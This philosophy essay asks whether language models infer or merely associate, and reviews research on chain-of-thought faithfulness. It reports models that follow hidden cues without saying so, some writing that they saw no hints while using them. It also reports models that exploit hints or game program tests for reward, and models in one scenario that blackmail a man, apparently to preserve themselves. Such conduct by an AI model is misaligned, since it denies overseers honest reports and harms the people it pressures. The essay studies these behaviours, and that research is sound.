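Gottlieb and colleagues explain the second premise by arguing that if a model had beliefs, they would be about patterns among words, such as that "wet" often comes after "rained". Nothing about the state of the streets follows from that. A model with such beliefs could reason correctly only about words, and would repeat the same mistake whenever it drew conclusions about streets.

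They reject the first premise because, they argue, a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong does not conclude that the pupil failed to infer. Since inferring is a kind of thinking, even a thoroughly irrational model would be a thinker.

The pupil is not the best example, because she presumably reasons well much of the time, whereas Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to evidence. It is doubtful that such a creature could have beliefs at all. Gottlieb and colleagues take a better example from the theory of built-in rules, on which a mind could contain a fallacious rule that leads from "G" and "if F, then G" to "F". If this were its only rule, it would reason badly every time but would still be following a rule.

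Gottlieb and colleagues believe that language models, if they think at all, are more likely to be *arational* than irrational thinkers, because the models only associate and never infer.

### How to tell an association from an inference

People can't be reasoned out of an association. In an example that Gottlieb and colleagues quote from Mandelbaum, someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then vomits. From then on, the smell of lutefisk makes her feel sick. Even if she learns that the fish was poisoned and lutefisk itself was not to blame, the smell will still make her feel sick.

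Further conditioning changes an association in one of two ways. In extinction, the subject repeatedly meets one of the two things without the other. Someone who salivates at the sound of a bell stops doing so after hearing it often enough without food. In counterconditioning, one of the two things acquires the opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Inferences can change without such conditioning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a person who learns that bananas are red and that all the yellow ones were part of an elaborate prank. She will stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

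Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a transition is associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and rational considerations cannot. They then go through the ways people can change what a finished model does.

In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and a procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers continue its pre-training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" hardly ever follows "sleep", it will gradually stop doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction.

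Engineers next fine-tune the model for a purpose such as conversation. People, or a second model standing in for them, score its replies, and the procedure adjusts the weights to raise the scores. A model that has picked up "that's a stupid question" from internet forums gets low scores for it and stops using it. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as counterconditioning, since the low score attaches a negative value to the reply.

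Temperature, T, controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides every token's score by T before working out the probabilities in the usual way. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. The setting is not specific to these two tokens. Gottlieb and colleagues compare changing it to using electrodes to make a person think of food whenever she does maths. We would learn nothing from this about whether she had been inferring or associating before. They conclude that changing the temperature does not directly change any transition.

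The first two classifications are less secure than they look. The Wikipedia articles that break the link between "sleep" and "furiously" are also excellent evidence that "furiously" seldom comes after "sleep", so anyone rationally estimating the next word would revise the estimate after reading them. It is hard to see how this example could distinguish extinction from persuasion. Training by scores also doesn't guarantee that the model learns an association, since a pupil could learn the procedure for long division from nothing but marks out of ten.

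But the test depends on whether the reasons people type to a model ever change its transitions, not on these two, because an associative transition is one that reasons cannot change.

### Typing a reason into the prompt

Gottlieb and colleagues recognise that chatting is the difficult case. A model that sees "x = 1 → y = 3", "x = 2 → y = 5" and "x = 3 → y = 7", and then "x = 4", can answer 9, as if it had worked out that y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like learning and does not look much like conditioning. They still deny that it is rational change, and their main argument has four steps:

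1. To change a transition rationally, a consideration has to become the thinker's motivating reason.
2. A consideration cannot be someone's motivating reason unless she believes it.
3. If a model has beliefs, its weights encode them.
4. The weights stay the same while people chat with the model.

It follows that nothing anyone types can become a model's motivating reason. The second step doesn't depend on Davidson's view that reasons are mental states, since people who think reasons are propositions or facts also say that a person must believe something to act on it.

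The third step is doubtful. It is plausible for *standing* beliefs, which a person has even when she isn't thinking about them, such as that Paris is in France. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts, and a model could hold a passing judgement in the numbers it computes for a particular prompt. Researchers already look for such things there. With the probes Chalmers describes, they can decode *Greg lives in Italy* from these internal states, and the network that played Othello changed its moves when researchers altered its internal record of the board. The weights did not change in either case.

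A reason need not leave a permanent trace. For example, a nurse might tell a man with severe amnesia, who cannot form lasting memories, that his soup is too hot, and he might wait before eating it. Even if he has forgotten the conversation ten minutes later, the heat of the soup was still his reason for waiting. A language model may differ from this man in important ways, including in whether it has reasons of its own.

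The argument also proves too much. Suppose a model followed every rule of logic perfectly, and a user typed in the premises. By the four steps above, those premises still could not be its reasons, because they would not be in the weights. The test was meant to assess how the model gets from its premises to its answer, but this result depends only on where the premises are stored.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding idea, that typed reasons change a model's answer rationally by redirecting its attention. In a language model, "attention" is the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others. They object by appealing to Susanna Siegel's view that we can judge someone's attention to be rational or irrational only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, a recruiter may look only at certain parts of a CV because of something she has inferred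 from a prejudice. To know whether a model's attention can be judged this way, we would first have to know whether the model infers, which is the question at issue. The objection is fair, but it also undermines the test, because if we can't count any typed reason as a rational influence until we know that models infer, no conversation could ever show that they do. Gottlieb and colleagues seem to see this, since they conclude only that chatting with a model doesn't change our evidence.

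It would be better to apply the test to one transition at a time. Suppose we tell a model that a clerk copied the allergy entry from another patient's file, and it stops recommending azithromycin. A reason seems to have changed its answer without any retraining. Jhang's models also shifted in the right direction on average when a sentence strengthened or weakened a conclusion. Such shifts could still come from associations, since the phrase "copied from another patient's file" might itself be linked to disregarding an entry. But this explanation does not work for meaningless words. GPT-4-turbo could prove conclusions from rules such as "If fum, then wozz", at least when the rules came in a convenient order. It is very unlikely that the model had a stored link between "fum" and "wozz" before it read the prompt, and it could not have acquired one afterwards because its weights were frozen.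 One could stretch "association" to cover links that last only as long as a prompt, but a user can undo those links by typing something else, so they would not be associations by the proposed test.

Other transitions in language models resemble the nausea at lutefisk. Guo and colleagues told two small models that a predictor was always wrong, but its suggestion still made the models more likely to choose the suggested answer. A model may well contain both sorts of transition, in which case the claim that it *only* associates is too strong.

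### Good and bad routes without inference

If Gottlieb and colleagues are right after all that every transition in a language model is associative, then no premise is ever a model's reason for its answer. The allergy is no more Model B's reason than it is Model A's. The chain is deviant every time a premise changes an answer that it supports, so the word "deviant" no longer distinguishes the two models. They still differ, but we would have to describe the difference as one between associations.

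One difference between the models is that Model A's link starts from a pair of words and Model B's starts from a representation of the patient as allergic. This can't be the whole difference between associating and inferring, because the depressive's association also connects the contents of two thoughts. In discussing that example, Shea treats both the inference and the association in such pairs as transitions that happen because of content, and looks for something more in the inference.

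The ingredient might be the link's history. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who eats a banana every morning and comes to associate eating a banana with eating something yellow. The link operates without logic once it exists, but it exists because bananas are yellow. Similarly, a model may associate penicillin allergy with azithromycin because the doctors whose writings it learned from prescribed the drug for that reason. The model would then be roughly like Roland, who does whatever his sensible friend would do. Neither the depressive's gloomy association nor a link between alarm and the last option in a list has such an origin. But Model A may also pass this test, because the words "allergic" and "penicillin" became linked to azithromycin through the same writings.

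Model A lacks the lioness's flexibility, because nothing else in the prompt can redirect its association. The same is true of the model whose alarm always favours the word "azithromycin". On this account, a good route from premise to answer would be an association that exists because the premise supports the answer, and that stops influencing the answer when the context removes that support.

Both requirements come in degrees, so there would be no exact point at which a route stopped being deviant. Gottlieb and colleagues would say that even the best of these routes is only an association. For Buckner, an association that is flexible enough is an inference, so the allergy could be Model B's reason even if the model only associates.

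## Cues that work through the model's written reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought, a premise can affect the answer directly or through that text. To test how much a reader can learn from the text, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### The hint experiment

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer and its chain of thought.
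2. She picks one of the wrong options and asks the question again, with a cue that points to that option.
3. She keeps the cases in which the model switches to the option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the new chain of thought in each of these cases and decides whether it acknowledges the cue.

The disclosure rate is the share of answer switches in which the model acknowledges the cue. Researchers usually call a chain of thought that leaves out an influential cue "unfaithful", because it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

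Tests of whether models mention the cues that change their answers go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In it, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar features of a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

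Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This gave 5,976 runs for each cue.

| Cue | What the prompt adds | Switches to the hinted option | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit access | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
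| Professor | A Stanford expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Position | Nothing, but the hinted option is now option A | 186 | not measured |

The cue about illicit access therefore changed the answer in about 54% of runs, and the cue about position did so in about 3%. Young ranks the professor above the grading system by influence, but these counts don't support that ranking. Disclosure varied as much between models as between cues, with models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

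DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of its switches in this study, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's cues were blunter, the judge may have used a looser standard, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model. Some comparisons between models are more reliable. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models, across several types of cue.

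Someone who sees only the final reply learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts in Young's study mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. Young suggests that models suppress what they have acknowledged in their reasoning. But the prompt told them to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning.

### Two faults that are easy to confuse

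The disclosure rate measures how often a model fails to cite a cause of its answer. Davidson's problem is about a consideration that causes the answer by the wrong route, whether or not the model cites it. Either fault can occur without the other. A model might give a professor's opinion the weight it deserves but never mention her. Another might write "the professor is an expert and she says B, so B" when any mention of the letter B would have had the same effect. Guo and colleagues' small models came close to this second case with the predictor that was always wrong.

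How often models disclose a cue depends on what counts as disclosure. Young judged each chain of thought in two ways, first by looking mainly for telltale phrases and then by asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the cue. For the professor cue, the disclosure rate among switches was 97.3% by the first method and 53.9% by the second. Either method could be wrong, but the most likely explanation is that the models often mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for agreeing with her.

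Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, distinguish between a model mentioning a cue, recording a decision to act on it, and depending on it. They measured the recorded decisions. Their cues revealed a user's leanings, for example on politics, before a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. All fifteen models recorded a decision to suit the user more often when the cue came in the user's own message than when it came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email. This gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. All fifteen also recorded such decisions more often when a summary stated the preference than when they had to infer it from raw messages.

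Gema and colleagues also report how often answers silently followed the cue, but that figure is harder to interpret. Between 43% and 58% of answers agreed with the user's side. The experimenters tested each question with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue would also have agreed about half the time.

### Hints that are evidence

Following a hint can be rational. Suppose a model gives an option a probability of 0.2 before reading that a professor favors it. Suppose also that professors are right on such questions 80% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the professor's opinion multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the probability to 0.75, so the model should switch. The professor in these experiments is always wrong, but the model can't tell that from the prompt.

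The other cues differ in how much evidence they provide. A leaked answer key is strong evidence about the official answer, though the way it leaked may be a reason not to use it. The grader's expected answer is evidence about which answer will earn marks, and usually about which is true. An earlier answer by the same model adds little to its present judgement. The move to position A is no evidence. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a subtler cue, in which a black square marks the correct option in every solved example and then a wrong option in the question itself. Although the square looks arbitrary, a reader who had seen the examples could reasonably expect it to mark the right answer again.

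When a model switches its answer because of the professor and doesn't mention her, its explanation is incomplete, but it may still have had a good reason to switch. So the disclosure rate is not an estimate of how many answers came about deviantly.

### A cue that selects the considerations

A cue can change a model's answer by changing which facts its written reasoning emphasizes, an influence with no close parallel in a model that answers at once. Suppose a patient with a throat infection had a mild rash after taking penicillin as a child, which is a reason to avoid amoxicillin. She also has a heart condition that azithromycin could make worse. Without a cue, the model writes mostly about her heart and recommends amoxicillin. When we add that a professor prefers azithromycin, the model writes mostly about the rash, mentions the heart in half a sentence, and recommends azithromycin "because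 of her reaction to penicillin". It doesn't mention the professor.

The professor's opinion gives some support to azithromycin and caused the recommendation, but the model doesn't seem to have weighed it. Instead, the opinion made the reasoning lopsided, much as the climber's wish made him nervous. If so, this is a deviant chain with written text as its intermediary. A good junior doctor might also look at the case again after hearing the professor's view, to find what she had seen in it, but he would reconsider the heart as well as the rash. The rash, however, is a real consideration that the model cites, and the sentences about it may well have produced the answer.

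### Direct and indirect effects

To see whether the text carries the influence, an experimenter can combine prompts and chains of thought that did not originally go together. Write x for the prompt without the cue and x_h for the prompt with it, c and c_h for the chains of thought the model writes in response to each, and p for the probability of the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use two quantities from the statistics of causation:

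direct effect = average of [p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

The direct effect comes from adding the cue while keeping the old reasoning in place. The indirect effect comes from putting in the reasoning that the cue produced while leaving the cue itself out. These are invented probabilities of azithromycin in the example:

| | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written with the cue |
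|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, while the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50. The remaining 0.05 is part of neither, because the cue has a slightly larger effect when the text already favors the answer it suggests.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains of thought that did not mention the cue. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. In Google's Gemma 3 (4B), the direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect on two of the sets, while in Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger when tags gave away the answer, and the indirect effect when black squares did. In the larger reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect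 with the tags was negative, which means that its written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely, so the considerations in that text can hardly explain how the cue led to the answer.

They conclude that a chain of thought can reflect how a model reached its answer without mentioning the cue. One of their other arguments is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the cue. For Gemma and the professor cue, that chance was close to 0.9 with sixteen chains, so they suggest that many omissions are just abbreviation. But a model that leaves the cue out of seven chains in eight would still reach 1 − (7/8)^16 ≈ 0.88. Their judge was also poor at recognising mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though some of their other results held when they kept only chains that contained none of the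 cue's words.

### Transplanting unfinished reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked at where in the text the influence enters. They gave a small reasoning model MMLU questions 100 times each, with and without a professor's wrong opinion, and kept 40 questions on which the opinion made the model choose that wrong answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, placed each fragment after the prompt *without* the professor, and let the model continue 100 times.

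The model gave the hinted answer more often as the fragment got longer. The rise was usually gradual, no single sentence caused it, and the model did not immediately correct itself. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The professor's opinion also made the model reconsider less. The word "Wait", which such models often write when they start to check their reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

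The transplants are good evidence that the text leads the model to the answer, but weaker evidence that the cue shaped the text. Macar and colleagues chose chains that had ended in the wrong answer, and a chain that had reached that answer without any hint would probably also lead the model back to it. Better evidence for the cue's role is the higher share of wrong answers with the hint and the missing "Waits".

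Their study of job applications resembles the case of the rash more closely. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The experimenters varied only the name on each résumé, to suggest a man or a woman, and a Black or a white candidate. They sorted the sentences in the model's reasoning into groups and measured how much each group moved the decision. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified, for example, pushed it strongly towards rejection. The names changed how often the model wrote some kinds of sentence. This helps explain biased decisions that the reasoning almost never attributes to the name. A recruiter who reads "she is overqualified" sees a relevant consideration that did influence the decision, but cannot tell whether the model would have raised it about the same résumé under another name.

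### Is the cited consideration the reason?

People do something similar in motivated reasoning, when their wishes steer how they look for and weigh evidence. Suppose a father hopes his daughter did not steal from a shop. He reads the whole police file, lingers over a witness who saw her elsewhere, and hurries past the camera footage. He concludes that she is innocent and cites the witness.

There is a good case that the witness is his reason. Her testimony supports his conclusion, he takes it to do so, and it convinced him. His hope only led him to attend to her, just as the juror's seat only let her hear the alibi. The model's text supports the same view, since the model wrote that the rash counts against amoxicillin and drew the conclusion. The transplants also suggest that such sentences influence even a model that was never given the cue.

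The juror, however, would have heard damaging testimony just as well from her seat, while the father's hope made him receptive only to testimony that favored his daughter. If the witness had turned out to have the wrong day, the father might have found another detail that cleared her. His belief would then have depended on his hope, and the witness would have been a replaceable means of reaching that belief.

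*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) presents evidence that seems to favour this second view for models. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a probe to predict whether each of three small models would switch to a hinted answer, using the model's internal state just before it began to reason. On chains of thought that never mentioned the hint, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the entire chain. A probe that used the state after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. At the start of the reasoning and near the end, another probe could identify the option named in the hint, but in the middle it did hardly better than chance, as if the model returned to the hint when it was about to answer.

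But the probe's advance prediction doesn't show that the answer was already settled, because the probe may have detected that the model was unsure, and an unsure model is easier to sway. The hints changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where the models could work out the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin also call every switch to the hinted answer "motivated", even when the model may have sensibly deferred to an expert.

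We could test the father by discrediting the witness, and the model by deleting the rash from the prompt and keeping the professor's opinion. If the model now recommends amoxicillin, the rash contributed to its original answer. If it finds a new objection to amoxicillin, the professor's opinion would probably have led it to reject the drug whatever the patient's history. That would still not show that the rash played no part in the first run, just as the unused chip in Niklaas's brain did not take away his reason for leaving. The cases differ, though, because the professor's opinion influenced the model's written reasoning, while the chip did nothing.

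The best description seems to be that the rash was a reason for the recommendation, but that the model's selection of the rash over the heart condition was not based on the patient's condition. The step from the rash to azithromycin can be good, and the fault lies earlier, in how the rash came to dominate the written reasoning. On Schlosser's account, the written sentences could act through their content. On Heering's account, the answer would still be deviant if nothing connects what explains the selection with what makes azithromycin the right drug.

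### What a route through the text establishes

An indirect effect shows that the written reasoning is not merely a story that the model tells about a finished decision. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose three more general requirements for a chain of thought C that leads from a prompt P to an answer A:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads the text is left with little uncertainty about the answer;
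- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the text;
- necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

For the last, they estimate g_t, how strongly a small change to token t would alter the model's score for its answer. Their measure is Σ g_t over the chain of thought divided by Σ g_t over all tokens. They checked their measures on two models, one of which disclosed hints in 89.4% of its switches and the other in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity ranked the two models as expected. But another measure of necessity, which compares the answer's probabilities with and without access to the chain of thought, was higher for the model that disclosed less.

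Davidson's climber would pass all three tests if we put his nervousness in the place of the model's written reasoning. We can predict whether he will lose his grip from how nervous he is. Once we know how nervous he is, knowing his wish doesn't improve the prediction, and if we calmed him he would hold on. The tests establish that an influence goes through the intermediary, which is true of every deviant chain of the climber's type.

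Text is a better intermediary to study than nerves because its sentences have meanings that can bear on the answer. But an influence can still pass through a sentence for the wrong reason. If a chain of thought ends "so the answer is B", transplanting it will raise the probability of B even if everything before that sentence had no effect on the answer. An experimenter could remove that sentence and apply the same tests to the chain of thought as to the prompt, such as paraphrasing the sentence about the rash or adding that another illness had caused it.

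Such edits can give misleading results. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to save themselves. Inserting a handwritten sentence expressing something such as doubt or ethical concern hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The rate fell much more, in some cases to zero, when the experimenters let the model generate many continuations and chose one with the same meaning as the handwritten sentence. A test that finds no effect may therefore show only that a sentence the model would never have written had little influence on it.

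In the same scenario, one stated reason had very little effect. The models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but these disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Keeping them out altogether barely changed the outcome, while sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail. The result supports this for the written sentences about survival. It is less clear for self-preservation itself, because the threat to the model remains in the prompt and could influence the plan without the model writing about survival.

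### Training the description or the route

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose cues. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. The training rewards reasoning that makes this prediction correct. If the reasoning misleads the second model, the first rewrites it to state the cue's influence and is trained on the new version. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b initially let readers detect 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed its answer. After training, they could detect 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases.

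Most of this gain came from the written reasoning, since a monitor that saw only the answers did about as well as before. Hase and Potts were also not trying to stop models from following cues. This suggests that training changed only how the models describe their reasoning. But the models write that description before they answer, so changing it may also change how a cue leads to the answer.

In one of their examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model wrote that this was minor, perhaps rude, but probably not morally unacceptable, and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge it unacceptable, then "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. The reasoning about the donut now supports the opposite answer, and only the deference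 supports the answer given. Perhaps the answer now depends on the sentence about deferring, in which case the model has a stated reason, though a bad one for a moral verdict. Or the woman's opinion may still affect the answer directly, and the sentence may accurately describe that influence without contributing to it. Hase and Potts measured how well a reader could predict the answers, which would be the same in both cases. Putting the new reasoning into a prompt without her opinion would help distinguish them.

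The training also helped much less with cues against an option, such as a label calling it incorrect. In a large Qwen model, a combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model may have learned to report certain kinds of influence more than influence in general. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training* instead aims to reduce the cue's influence, which leaves nothing to disclose where it succeeds.

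Jia and colleagues changed the route by altering the training updates. Ordinary training by reward can strengthen any path to the right answer, including one that runs straight from the prompt. They modified the updates in several ways, for instance by letting only the tokens of the chain of thought contribute to what the model learns. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess without mentioning it, and altering the guess in the prompt increasingly affected the answer more than altering it in the reasoning. With most of the modified methods, the two effects stayed about equal or the effect of altering the reasoning became larger.

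Changing how a cue influences an answer does not necessarily improve the answer. Jia and colleagues trained a larger model on mathematics without hints, then gave it wrong ones. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training did, but its reasoning kept revealing this, while the other model's reasoning revealed it less and less. When they trained models to repair faulty programs, the models learned to write tables of expected outputs, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Most of the modified methods made this trick visible in the reasoning but did not stop it. In the arithmetic task, however, copying the professor may be sensible for a small model that would otherwise be right less than three-quarters of the time. If it writes down her guess and answers accordingly, it cites a consideration that supports its answer and, on this evidence, helps to produce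 it.

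## Whether a language model has reasons of its own

The small model that copies a professor's guess cites something that supports its answer. But we may doubt that a model can have any reasons at all, good or bad, and this doubt leads to a general objection:

1. A causal chain is deviant only if some state of the agent, such as a wish or a belief, would justify what the agent does.
2. Language models have no such states.
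3. So a language model's answers have causes, but none of the causal chains is deviant.

On this view, asking whether the allergy was Model A's reason is like asking whether the cold was a pond's reason for freezing.

### The fire and the sleeping man

Suppose gas catches fire in a house, and the explosion throws a sleeping man through an open window onto the lawn. The fire was an excellent reason to leave the house, and it caused him to leave, but he had no wish or belief about it. A fact can therefore cause what it would justify without first causing any state of mind.

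The sleeping man's case isn't puzzling, because he plainly did nothing. Davidson's climber is puzzling because his want and belief fit what his hands do and cause it, yet he doesn't act on them. So the objection is right that a case like the climber's requires states that at least register the consideration. A model without such states would be in the sleeping man's position every time a premise changed its answer.

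### Doubts about whether models have reasons

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to machines. A robot's behaviour clearly has explanatory reasons, since its programming and surroundings together explain what it does. A language model's training and prompt explain its behaviour in the same way. Sandis asks whether robots can also act for motivating reasons, which are considerations that they take to favour what they do. He thinks this matters if machines are going to make important decisions for us.

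According to *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), explaining a decision by reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and opaque models don't meet this condition.

Keshet argues for a similar conclusion from how language models work. When someone sees a dog in the yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it has this meaning for her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer because their training captures regularities in how people use language, not what is true.

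He also denies that drawing a token at random amounts to choosing. Randomness makes the output unpredictable without making the model its author. If a model writes several lines of reasoning and software takes the most common answer, that isn't choosing either, because nothing in the process weighs the answers as competing reasons.

Keshet is right about the random draw, but it matters little here. If the software always picks the most probable token, there is no draw, and we can still ask why "azithromycin" was the most probable.

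His claim that reasons don't guide a model's outputs is less secure. He mainly wants to show that models are not morally responsible, and he thinks responsibility requires an agent who can own her actions and answer for them. A two-year-old can't do much of this, but she still acts for a reason when she drags a chair to the cupboard because the biscuits are on the top shelf.

Keshet also contrasts behaviour governed by statistical correlations with control that responds to reasons. The two are compatible, because the first concerns how a model came to behave as it does and the second concerns what the behaviour depends on. Training on correlations in text could produce Model A, which reacts to two words, or Model B, which responds to the patient's condition. We have to test a model to find out which it resembles. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pre-training,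 but later training scores replies sampled from the model and can reward a correct answer, not just a likely one.

### Representations without settled goals

The comparison with a thermometer suggests that a model's internal states are about things only because we interpret them that way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein review the evidence on this using conditions drawn from the main philosophical theories of representation. For example, an internal state must carry information about the world and help to cause what the system does. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions.

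A model that reads "I ate these" should favour "apples" over "apple" as the next word. If an experimenter finds the internal state that seems to mark "these" as plural, she can change it to singular and check whether "apple" becomes more likely. Researchers have used this method to find representations of grammatical number that affect a model's output. Others traced the steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that many of the same internal features are active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. They also found that when the model writes poetry, features for possible rhymes become active before it writes the line that leads to them.

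This weakens the comparison with a thermometer, which can't represent that Greg has a fever and his brother doesn't. But it doesn't show that the states mean anything *to* the model, as Keshet requires, and it is hard to see what experiment could.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful about beliefs, desires and intentions, which also require stable dispositions to act. They point out that users set the goals of current agents, and that these agents usually start each session with no memory of the last. They think instability is the most serious threat, because a slightly different prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each session produces a separate agent, so the agent in one session might want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs. They regard the question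 as open.

The instability complicates the evidence about surface features. We can call the climber's slip deviant only because his wants usually guide his hands. If his hands opened and closed without any regular connection to what he seemed to want, we would eventually stop saying that he wanted anything. Similarly, if a model's answers mostly followed wording and position, we would have little basis for saying it had reasons, and so little basis for calling any of its answers deviant. GPT-5 is a better candidate for having reasons, and so for giving deviant answers, since shuffling the options hardly changed its answers in Ku's test.

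### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention so that experimenters can look for it in machines. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would find another action just as good were that action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

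In their formal version, π is what the agent does, π̂ is something else it could have done, and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π

and no smaller set would do. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed.)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and losing the garage is worth −20. Burning it is worth 80, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were sure of the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. If both outcomes were sure to happen anyway, leaving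 the garage alone would also be worth 100, but the payment alone is enough for that, so the condition about smaller sets excludes the car's destruction.

This version relies on counterfactuals, but also refers to the agent's beliefs and preferences. Ward and colleagues use the beliefs to handle Chisholm's nervous nephew, whom they call Louis and who runs over his uncle without recognising him. Louis didn't intend the death because he didn't believe that hitting this pedestrian would kill his uncle. But suppose Louis had recognised his uncle at the crossing, and the sight had made him lose control. He would then have had that belief, but still would not have run his uncle over on purpose. Ward and colleagues could reply that their definition covers only what an agent decides, and that losing control is not a decision. That seems correct, but we would then need to know which movements come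 from a decision, which is close to the question Davidson could not answer.

Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it would behave differently were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that does the best thing under every possible change to its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. For other systems, the behavioural version is very permissive. A thermostat turns the heating off if something else warms the room, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is this broad, and say that it suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent.

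Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 comes close enough to having reasons of its own. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help. But the model may have learned only that mentions of an ambulance often appear alongside more detailed medical advice.

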